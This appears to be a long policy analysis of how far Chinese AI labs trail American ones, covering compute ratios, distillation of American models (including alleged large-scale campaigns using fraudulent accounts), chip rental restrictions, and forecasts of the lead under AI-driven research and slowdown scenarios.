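The estimates agree more closely on the number of months than on the assumptions behind them. IFP's report gives a compute ratio of 10 and a current lead of eight months, which would be 15 months without distillation. For that to fit the formula, effective compute would have to grow only about sixfold a year, and distillation would be equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute.

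Two of ChinaTalk's own claims are also hard to reconcile with a 13-month American lead from compute alone. ChinaTalk thinks release dates hide two months of the American lead. That would make the real lag about nine months and leave only four for everything Chinese labs learn from American ones. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months, because they also copy methods, steal secrets and buy data after it gets cheaper. Both claims can be true only if compute alone would put American labs at least 15 months ahead.

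### How a stronger model's answers save compute

Google researchers first developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The original technique needs information from inside the stronger "teacher" model that commercial services don't reveal. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, developers instead collect the teacher's answers and train their own model to predict them.

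The biggest saving is in reinforcement learning, where every failed attempt uses compute. Suppose a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token solves a hard programming problem once in 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so one correct solution takes 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP. A follower that gets the solution from a stronger model can train on it at six FLOP per parameter per token, which takes 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or about a thirtieth as much. The follower also has to pay for the answer, which would cost 30 cents at $15 per million tokens.

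Copying a solution saves more compute on harder problems. If the model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, using the copied solution would take over 300 times less compute. If it never succeeded, RL would have nothing to reinforce, and the copied solution might be the only practical way to start.

SemiAnalysis's breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute gives a rough idea of how much compute distillation could save overall. It projects that post-training will take 55% of their compute and pretraining 7% in late 2026. A follower that would otherwise divide its compute the same way would have to replace about 85% of its post-training compute with distillation to cut the total for the two stages to a quarter. In early 2024, when post-training took 5% and pretraining 67%, replacing all post-training would have saved only 7% of that total.

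Distillation should therefore have become much more valuable since 2024, but Chinese labs lag by about as much as they did at the end of that year. Perhaps a widening compute gap cancelled the gain, or perhaps distillation saves less than the fourfold estimate implies. This calculation leaves out the benefit of also using text from stronger models in pretraining.

Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but can't reproduce a whole model. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that models usually need large-scale RL of their own to reason well across many kinds of task. A follower still has to build the systems for that RL, even if distillation gives it a much better starting point.

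### What the experiments found

DeepSeek tested distillation by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Epoch AI compares them on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
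| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored 3 points below R1 on MATH and 9.4 points below on GPQA. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI infers that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score at least a hundredfold on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA.

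Hindustan Times reports a similar result for a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A gain that large would take about 100 times the training compute if scores on this test rose with compute at the rate Mertens and colleagues found for a general exam. The model improved on the kind of problem it had just practised, so the result doesn't show that 800,000 examples can replace a hundredfold compute advantage in general.

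Worked solutions can teach a model how to approach a type of problem, and its pretraining has usually covered much of the mathematics already. But they can't supply all the facts a small model never learned or has no room to store. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model. If they target skills that benchmarks measure, benchmark scores will rise more than general ability.

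The evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on the gain from distillation, which was only one part of the model's training. At G = 13, a sixfold saving in compute corresponds to a little over eight months.

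OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are well behind on some benchmarks. These examples don't isolate the effect of distillation, but they make a several-fold gain from it plausible and a hundredfold gain across the board very unlikely.

Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used several hundred times as much compute, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, to turn its V3 model into R1.

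### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. MiniMax allegedly generated roughly 13 million of them, mostly on coding by agents. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

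The alleged scale was much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

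Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. If those three companies' 186 million later exchanges were about as long, they would contain some 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 350 times the number used to distill R1, though many exchanges were probably repetitive or of little use for training.

These counts don't measure how much any Chinese model improved. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Qwen3.7-Max, the first Chinese model to match Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, came out in May 2026, so most of the exchanges counted from May to July came too late to help train it. The alleged total rose more than tenfold between the February and September disclosures, but there was no obvious lasting fall in the lag. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, and Alibaba's later models may have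 benefited more.

A lab can also learn from a rival's model without distilling it. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments and research new model designs. A researcher with a better coding assistant can run more experiments, even if the lab never trains on anything the assistant writes.

China's commerce ministry has said the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* reports that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Interviewed in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute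 at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Distillation is a standard technique. Google distills its smaller Gemini models from larger ones, and The Straits Times found that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described training a Qwen model on about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. The legal dispute is about fake accounts and the companies' terms of service. Distillation saves a lab the same amount of compute with or without permission.

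A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor, and says public information doesn't show how much it contributes. Her view is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's calculation, which attributes the whole difference between the predicted 13 months and the actual lag to distillation. If the fourfold advantage is instead split evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between distillation and other kinds of learning, distillation provides only a twofold advantage, equivalent to a little over three months.

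The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag of a few months is a sign of distillation, because under distillation each Chinese release would follow an American one after a regular delay. But the formula also predicts a steady lag if the compute ratio, the efficiency advantage and the growth rate stay constant. Only the length of the lag suggests that Chinese labs are getting outside help.

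Many of the people making these estimates have an interest in the answer. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, and IFP recommends similar measures. Chinese labs and officials have an equally clear interest in playing distillation down. Anthropic seems to believe its own case, since its new restrictions could cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. But a company might accept such a loss just to stop cheap imitations of its product, and even a sincere belief wouldn't make the industry's seven-month estimate accurate.

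### Data as an input of its own

A follower can also save money by waiting for training data to become cheaper. Labs buy expert-written examples and RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a simulated workspace and an automatic check of the result. According to ChinaTalk, frontier labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them to more buyers at much lower prices months later.

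Suppose a leader spends $100 million on compute and $20 million on environments, while a follower has $30 million in total. If the follower buys the environments immediately, it has $10 million left for compute, a tenth of the leader's amount. If it waits until they cost $2 million, it has $28 million left, and the compute ratio falls from 10 to about 3.6. At G = 13, that reduces the lag from 11 months to 6. But if the price takes more than six months to fall, the wait delays the follower more than its smaller compute budget does.

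Data can also leak or change hands illegally. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a major supplier of training datasets to American labs, and Toner says much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Anthropic says resellers of access to its models often save users' conversations without their knowledge and sell them to other labs.

Users' interactions are another source of training data. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese labs distill because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from the companies' other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not yet publicly caught any of these large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it has measured, so companies with a lot of user data are evidently still tempted to distill. Shopping and messaging data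 may be a poor substitute for long records of agents writing software.

Reinforcement learning partly protects the leader's advantage when good human-written text runs short, because the model's own attempts at a task become training data. A lab with ten times the compute can generate and check about ten times as many attempts. It can also serve more users and learn from what they do. So a shortage of human text probably weakens a compute lead less than it would have in 2023.

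The skills that the leader's model gains in training show up in its answers, which followers can collect. Compute still determines who can produce the best new data first, but the leader has trouble keeping the benefit to itself after it releases the model.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, American companies and the US government began to reduce both advantages that Chinese labs get from abroad, data from American models and rented chips. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted what outsiders can learn about their models' reasoning and did more to detect mass collection of model outputs. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers now get 90 to 99% less data. The US Commerce Department also tightened its rules on Asian data centres renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware, and the US government announced further limits on 16 November.

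Rented chips matter for the best Chinese models. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) concludes that China is relying more and more on American technology to keep its lag at six to eight months.

The formula gives a rough prediction for each change. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute includes about 1 million rented H100e out of 2.8 million. If China lost all of them and the labs' compute fell by the same proportion, the ratio of 16 would rise to about 25. With G = 13 and the fourfold estimate for distillation, the eventual lag in months would be:

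| | Chip rental continues | Rental ends completely |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation continues | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Distillation ends completely | 13 | 15 |

If distillation is worth only a twofold gain, ending it would add about three months to the lag rather than 6.5. Losing rented chips would add two months, so it would be hard to tell from the total lag alone which loss had caused it. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months, which is consistent with a complete loss of rental, a partial loss of distillation, or some of both.

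The lag would also take time to reach its new value, because existing Chinese models don't get worse when distillation stops. It can grow by at most a month each month. If a fourfold efficiency advantage disappeared overnight, Chinese labs would need 6.5 months of ordinary growth to train an equally good model without it. Chinese progress would stall for about half a year, then resume 13 months behind. In practice, labs still have the data they collected earlier, which should make any slowdown more gradual.

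Even a 99% cut might leave enough data to be useful. One per cent of 1.4 trillion tokens is 14 billion, more than three times the number used to distill R1. But several labs would have to divide those tokens, and answers without the reasoning behind them are less useful for training. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

The evidence so far is mostly early reports of trouble. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with the restrictions on reasoning. But late in the year, estimates still put the overall lag at about six or seven months, close to the long-run average. Developers had probably done much of the training for models released in October or November before the restrictions took effect, so even a large effect might not be visible before spring 2027.

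The size of the gap before the restrictions is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models. Mozilla based the estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete, using data up to 1 September. Epoch AI measures something different, so a rise from Mozilla's 4.4 months to Epoch AI's six or seven would be weak evidence that the gap had grown. Mozilla also calculated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that was right, the gap was closing before the restrictions, and even a constant lag afterwards would suggest that the restrictions had some effect.

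Comparing mathematics with coding could help show whether a growing Chinese lag comes from less distillation or fewer chips. ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning matters most when the visible answer contains little information, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. In coding, the finished program remains visible, and a lab can test it. If distillation was the main source of help, hiding the reasoning should make the Chinese lag grow faster in mathematics than in coding. A loss of chips should slow progress in both.

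Comparing labs could also help. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that the company would not distill other companies' models. ByteDance should therefore suffer less from the new restrictions than Moonshot or Alibaba, but losing rented chips could still hurt it. The comparison will be imperfect because companies own different numbers of chips, and a lab with less compute may also depend more on distillation.

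Chip limits can make distillation less effective, as IFP notes and the R1 experiments suggest. A lab with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, and smaller students learn less from the same teacher. The efficiency advantage E may therefore shrink as the compute ratio R grows, and losing both chips and data could set Chinese labs back by more than the 15 months in the table.

### Closing the gap and overtaking

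Zhang refused to distill because he thought distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leader but make it hard to surpass the leader, according to Hindustan Times, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost's paraphrase of his comments. Hindustan Times compares a company that distills to a water-skier, who can at times go faster than the boat but can't overtake it.

The basic argument is that a follower can learn from the leader's model only the skills that model already has, so the benefit shrinks as the follower gets closer. Of the ways a lab can make up for having less compute, Epoch AI thinks only finding better methods of its own gives it a chance to overtake the leader.

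Relying on a rival may also discourage a lab from developing that ability. AI Under Heaven compares China's position to that of the Soviet Union, whose attempts to copy American chips exactly left it permanently behind. The newsletter acknowledges that Chinese labs have made important inventions, but argues that most have gone into products that imitate American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't close the gap between imitation and originality.

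However, a distilled model can exceed its teacher's average performance. If a teacher solves a problem in half its attempts, the follower can train on only the correct solutions. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers, then improve the result further with RL. The follower can use the compute it saved on old skills to learn new ones, and Epoch AI agrees that catching up makes it easier to get ahead later.

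There are already some results of this kind on particular skills. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a widely followed coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that distilled models are no longer always inferior, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. But no Chinese model has set a record on the ECI, so the argument that imitators can't take the overall lead has held so far.

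We can't tell from that record whether distillation or a shortage of chips has kept Chinese labs from going further. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would find it hard to overtake the leader even if it had never copied anything. ByteDance can afford to give up distillation because it has other sources of revenue, though Zhang has acknowledged that doing so is causing it to fall behind for now.

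## Forecasts of the lead that compute will buy

Forecasts of the American lead over China in 2027 and 2028 range from 3 to 24 months. Nearly all the forecasters expect the United States to keep several times as much compute as China. They disagree mainly about how much of it each country will devote to its best project, and how much help Chinese labs will keep getting from abroad.

### From three months to two years

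The AI Futures Project forecast the shortest lead, predicting in 2025 that China would trail by three to six months through 2028. The forecast assumes that China pools its chips by 2027, which would leave the largest American project with only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. That ratio amounts to a lead of two or three months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The group called its assumptions conservative and expected a longer lead if any of them failed.

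China doesn't seem to have pooled its chips so far. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still hold large stockpiles of their own, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, while smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face a much worse shortage. The measured lag has averaged seven months, a little longer than the forecast. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was using a lead of four to eight months, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*.

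In April 2026, Epoch AI made a vaguer forecast that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and because China would struggle to expand its own chip production quickly. After that, it said, too much depends on future export rules, smuggling and how hard the Chinese government pushes. It also quoted Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, as saying that the gap might be widening.

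Tang sounded more confident in June. Hindustan Times reports that Elon Musk had predicted a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". The United States restricted chip rental five months later. In December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match Claude Mythos, which is roughly as capable as Fable.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts the longest lead. The United States and its allies might be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off China's access to foreign data centres and disrupted distillation. Without those measures, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay a few months behind. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and every policy it recommends would help its business, so the estimate needs checking against independent evidence.

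The lag formula supports the lower half of the range. Remote access supplies nearly a quarter of Chinese AI compute and smuggling supplies another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times. If China lost both, the American compute advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.8, which would add less than three months to the lead if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If ending distillation added another 6.5 months, the lead would rise from seven months to about 16. At the same growth rate, a 24-month lead would require an effective compute ratio of 169 to 1, far above any published estimate.

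Anthropic argues for forecasting a larger lead because a compute advantage compounds as AI models increasingly help to find better methods. This effect would matter most if the leader could keep its methods secret.

### The forecast of parity in 2025

In a commentary republished by RAND in May 2025, Lennart Heim predicted that China would probably match American models that year. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or try out as many new ones. Similarly, China could set aside enough chips for one important training run even though it had far fewer in total.

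Chinese models had not reached parity with American ones on the ECI by the end of December 2025. None had scored as high as OpenAI's o3, released that April, though Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of it. The best American model by then scored 8 points above o3. China was therefore eight or nine months behind, slightly more than its average lag since 2023.

Recorded Future (2025), a security company, made a more accurate forecast that same month. It estimated that China lagged by three to six months and expected it to remain a close second, with models that might lead at times or in some sectors. Kimi K3's first place on a coding leaderboard in 2026 fits that forecast.

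In April 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI had only just matched GPT-5 Pro, which was six months old. Some reports still gave the impression that Heim had been right, including *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), which described a Stanford report to that effect the same month.

Heim's premise was sound, since China has enough chips for many training runs the size of GPT-5's. But he probably underestimated how much compute labs need before the final run to find out which methods work.

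Heim was more interested in what happens after training, though. If AI systems can do the work of remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. He expected the United States to have this advantage even when individual models were equally good. Revenue offers some support for this, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But American companies also have better models and richer customers, and many Chinese labs give their models away, so compute can't explain the whole difference.

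### When AI does the research

AI research has so far needed people as well as chips, and buying more chips doesn't give a lab more people. Once models can do most of the research, a lab with more compute can run more copies of them as researchers and more experiments at once. If it also has the best model, its AI researchers are better too.

Under the formula for research output used earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a lab with ten times its rival's compute and the same number of human researchers would produce about 4.6 times as much research. If the researchers were AI models and the lab also had ten times as many of them, it would produce ten times as much, provided they didn't get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

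*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies on this mechanism to argue that an American compute advantage of nine to one will increasingly become an advantage in speed and manpower. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the mechanism a wildcard and thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

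Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a model of what comes next. Capability is an index that runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Its pace is:

pace = constant × 10^capability × (research compute)^0.5

The middle term makes research ten times as productive at the end of the index as at the start, because better models do better research. The last term is the square root of compute, so at equal capability, a lab with four times its rival's research compute advances twice as fast.

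Gan's paper is about labs that race each other, but the equation can also compare a leader and a follower. Suppose both start at 0 on the same day, double their compute every six months, and learn nothing from each other. The leader takes 18 months to reach 1, as in the paper.

| Leader's compute advantage | Leader's pace at equal capability | Lag at capability 0.5 | Lag at capability 1 | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1 |
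|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 2 times the follower's | 7.9 months | 8.6 months | 0.26 |
| 16 to 1 | 4 times the follower's | 17.5 months | 18.7 months | 0.11 |

A head start has a similar effect on pace. If two labs have equal compute but one starts at a capability of 0.05 and the other at 0, the leader's models make it 12% faster than its rival. This widens the gap in capability, which makes the leader faster still. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.68 and the leader's research is about twice as productive, the same boost that a fourfold compute advantage would have given it.

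These forecasts rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan assumes the square root, the tenfold rise in productivity and the growth of compute, and also assumes that labs put half their compute into research. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The choice of a square root matters a great deal: with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 16-fold advantage would make research only 2.3 times as fast, and with an exponent of 1 it would make it 16 times as fast.

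### More capability, but not necessarily more time

In the head-start example, the capability gap grows from 0.05 to 0.32, but the follower's lag in reaching the leader's level shrinks from 3.5 months at the start to 1.4 months at the end.

This is because the follower also speeds up when it reaches the higher levels. It goes through the same fast stretch as the leader, slightly later and with more chips than the leader had. If compute stayed constant, the lag would stay exactly the same while the capability gap grew.

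In the model, a compute advantage lengthens the lag up to a limit. With a compute ratio of 4 to 1, the follower needs 12 months to build up the compute the leader has now, and the lag cannot exceed those 12 months if both labs started together. With a ratio of 16 to 1, the limit is 24 months. The lag is close to its final value by the halfway mark. Over the leader's last three months, the capability gap in the 4-to-1 case more than doubles, from 0.32 to 0.74, while the lag grows by less than a month.

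AI-driven research could therefore make a lead much more valuable without making it much longer. In Gan's model, the leader takes 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. When the leader finished, a rival following the same path three months behind would be halfway, and one seven months behind would be a quarter of the way.

The lag in months is still the right measure for predicting when China will have a given capability. The capability gap matters more if the concern is what the leader could do in the meantime, such as break into the follower's computers or design better chips.

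The calculation also leaves out copying from the leader, which would shorten the lag. But copying might get harder just as AI research accelerates. Epoch AI notes that leading labs could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Followers without access couldn't collect answers from those models.

### What a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would slow down too, so an American lead of seven months could survive a delay of more than seven months. It compared the Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had made a similar point in August, arguing that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal.

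ChinaTalk first considers limits on what labs can use, such as a cap on compute or on automated research, and concludes that these would remove a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The lag formula gives a similar result for moderate cuts. If American labs gave up half their compute and effective compute grew 13-fold a year, a 6.5-month lead would fall to about 3.3 months. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute used for research causes a similar delay, lengthening the 18-month period to 22.1 months.

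A deeper cut is riskier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capability by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% would reduce a 16-to-1 American advantage to less than 4 to 1. If Chinese labs still learned enough from American ones to make their training four times as efficient, the two sides would be about level.

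The advantage Chinese labs get from copying would shrink as they caught up. Without it, the remaining compute ratio would put American labs about six months ahead. The real result should lie between a tie and a six-month American lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* works through the extreme case, in which the leader stops completely. What the follower learns from the leader each month is proportional to the capability gap, so the learning fades as the gap closes. With a six-month lead and constant research speed, the paper's formula gives these catch-up times:

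| Share of the follower's progress that came from the leader | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Half | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
| 90% | 15.4 |

The paper's main example uses 12 months, which implies a share of about 80%. But the 12 months are an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the 80% is not evidence that Chinese labs depend that much on American ones.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs lag by six or seven months with outside help and would lag by 13 or 14 without it, which suggests a similar range. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs could still use the American models already released to reach the same level, but those models would be much less useful for going beyond it. A halt of under six months would then preserve the American lead, and one of well over a year would probably lose it.

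Slowing down is safer for the leader than stopping. Suppose a leader six months ahead drops to three-quarters of its normal pace. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in two years. A follower that got half its progress from the leader closes only half the gap, because it slows down as it gets closer. In this model, the leader keeps first place as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could on its own.

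Even a leader that loses first place might regain it. In the paper's main example, the leader waits for three years and its rival overtakes it, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the end of the capability index first. It can catch up because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. That figure follows from the assumed 12 months, and a leader would be unwise to rely on it. The follower could also do a lot of damage while ahead.

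In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would get new models to learn from six months later. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it.

The gap between public releases could still shrink. Suppose Chinese labs are nine months behind American labs in completing models but seven months behind in releasing them, because American labs wait two months to release and Chinese labs release at once. If American labs then started waiting eight months, and the lag in completion grew to 12 months because Chinese labs had less to learn from, Chinese models would come out only four months after American ones. If Chinese labs didn't depend on American releases, the lag in completion would stay at nine months and the gap between releases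 would fall to one month.

Customers and politicians would see the gap between public models, so delaying releases could look like handing China the lead even if it left American labs further ahead. A delay also wouldn't stop leaks through spies or talkative researchers.

People also disagree about how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies could coordinate to get it without giving up the American lead. One year is plausible on ChinaTalk's figures, but two years would require either slowing development rather than halting it, or the longer lead that Amodei also wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably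 need an agreement with China.

An agreement to pause wouldn't keep the lead, measured in months, constant either. If both countries paused but kept buying chips, a follower that secretly resumed work would have more compute than when the pause began. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the capability gap stays the same.

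### How the lead could shrink

The strongest argument that the lead will shrink is based on the progress of Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese AI chips, the speed at which they move data to and from memory, grew by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% for other chips. Nvidia's B200 still has almost twice the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Closing that gap would take about seven years at those average rates, though Epoch AI thinks the next generation of Chinese chips could close it.

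Quantity is a bigger problem for China's chipmakers than quality. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a type of fast memory that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Heim estimated that a cluster equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia B200s would need 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to run as one system.

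American restrictions may also speed up the switch to Chinese chips, as an industry researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. A bigger market gives Chinese chipmakers more money and customer feedback, but they still can't buy advanced lithography machines.

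The AI Futures Project thinks that loose enforcement of export controls would let the American lead shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead beyond 2035. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that China plans to take ten years to catch up in chip production.

Electricity and money could limit the American side. City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China* points out that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and that the state-owned Bank of China pledged about $140 billion for AI computing centres. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that spare power is little use without advanced chips. That seems right for the next year or two, but less so as China makes more chips, especially if American companies have to wait for power stations or their investors lose patience.

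If American compute grew only 2.5-fold a year while Chinese compute grew fourfold, a tenfold American advantage would disappear in about five years. If growth slowed in both countries, China's lag would instead lengthen.

Extra compute could also speed up research less than it does now. If research pace rose with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, a 16-fold compute advantage would only double the pace rather than quadruple it.

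Most of these changes would take until the 2030s to have much effect. The AI Futures Project says that China will be in a strong position if AI-driven research doesn't take off until then. If it takes off in 2028, Chinese labs will probably still be short of chips.
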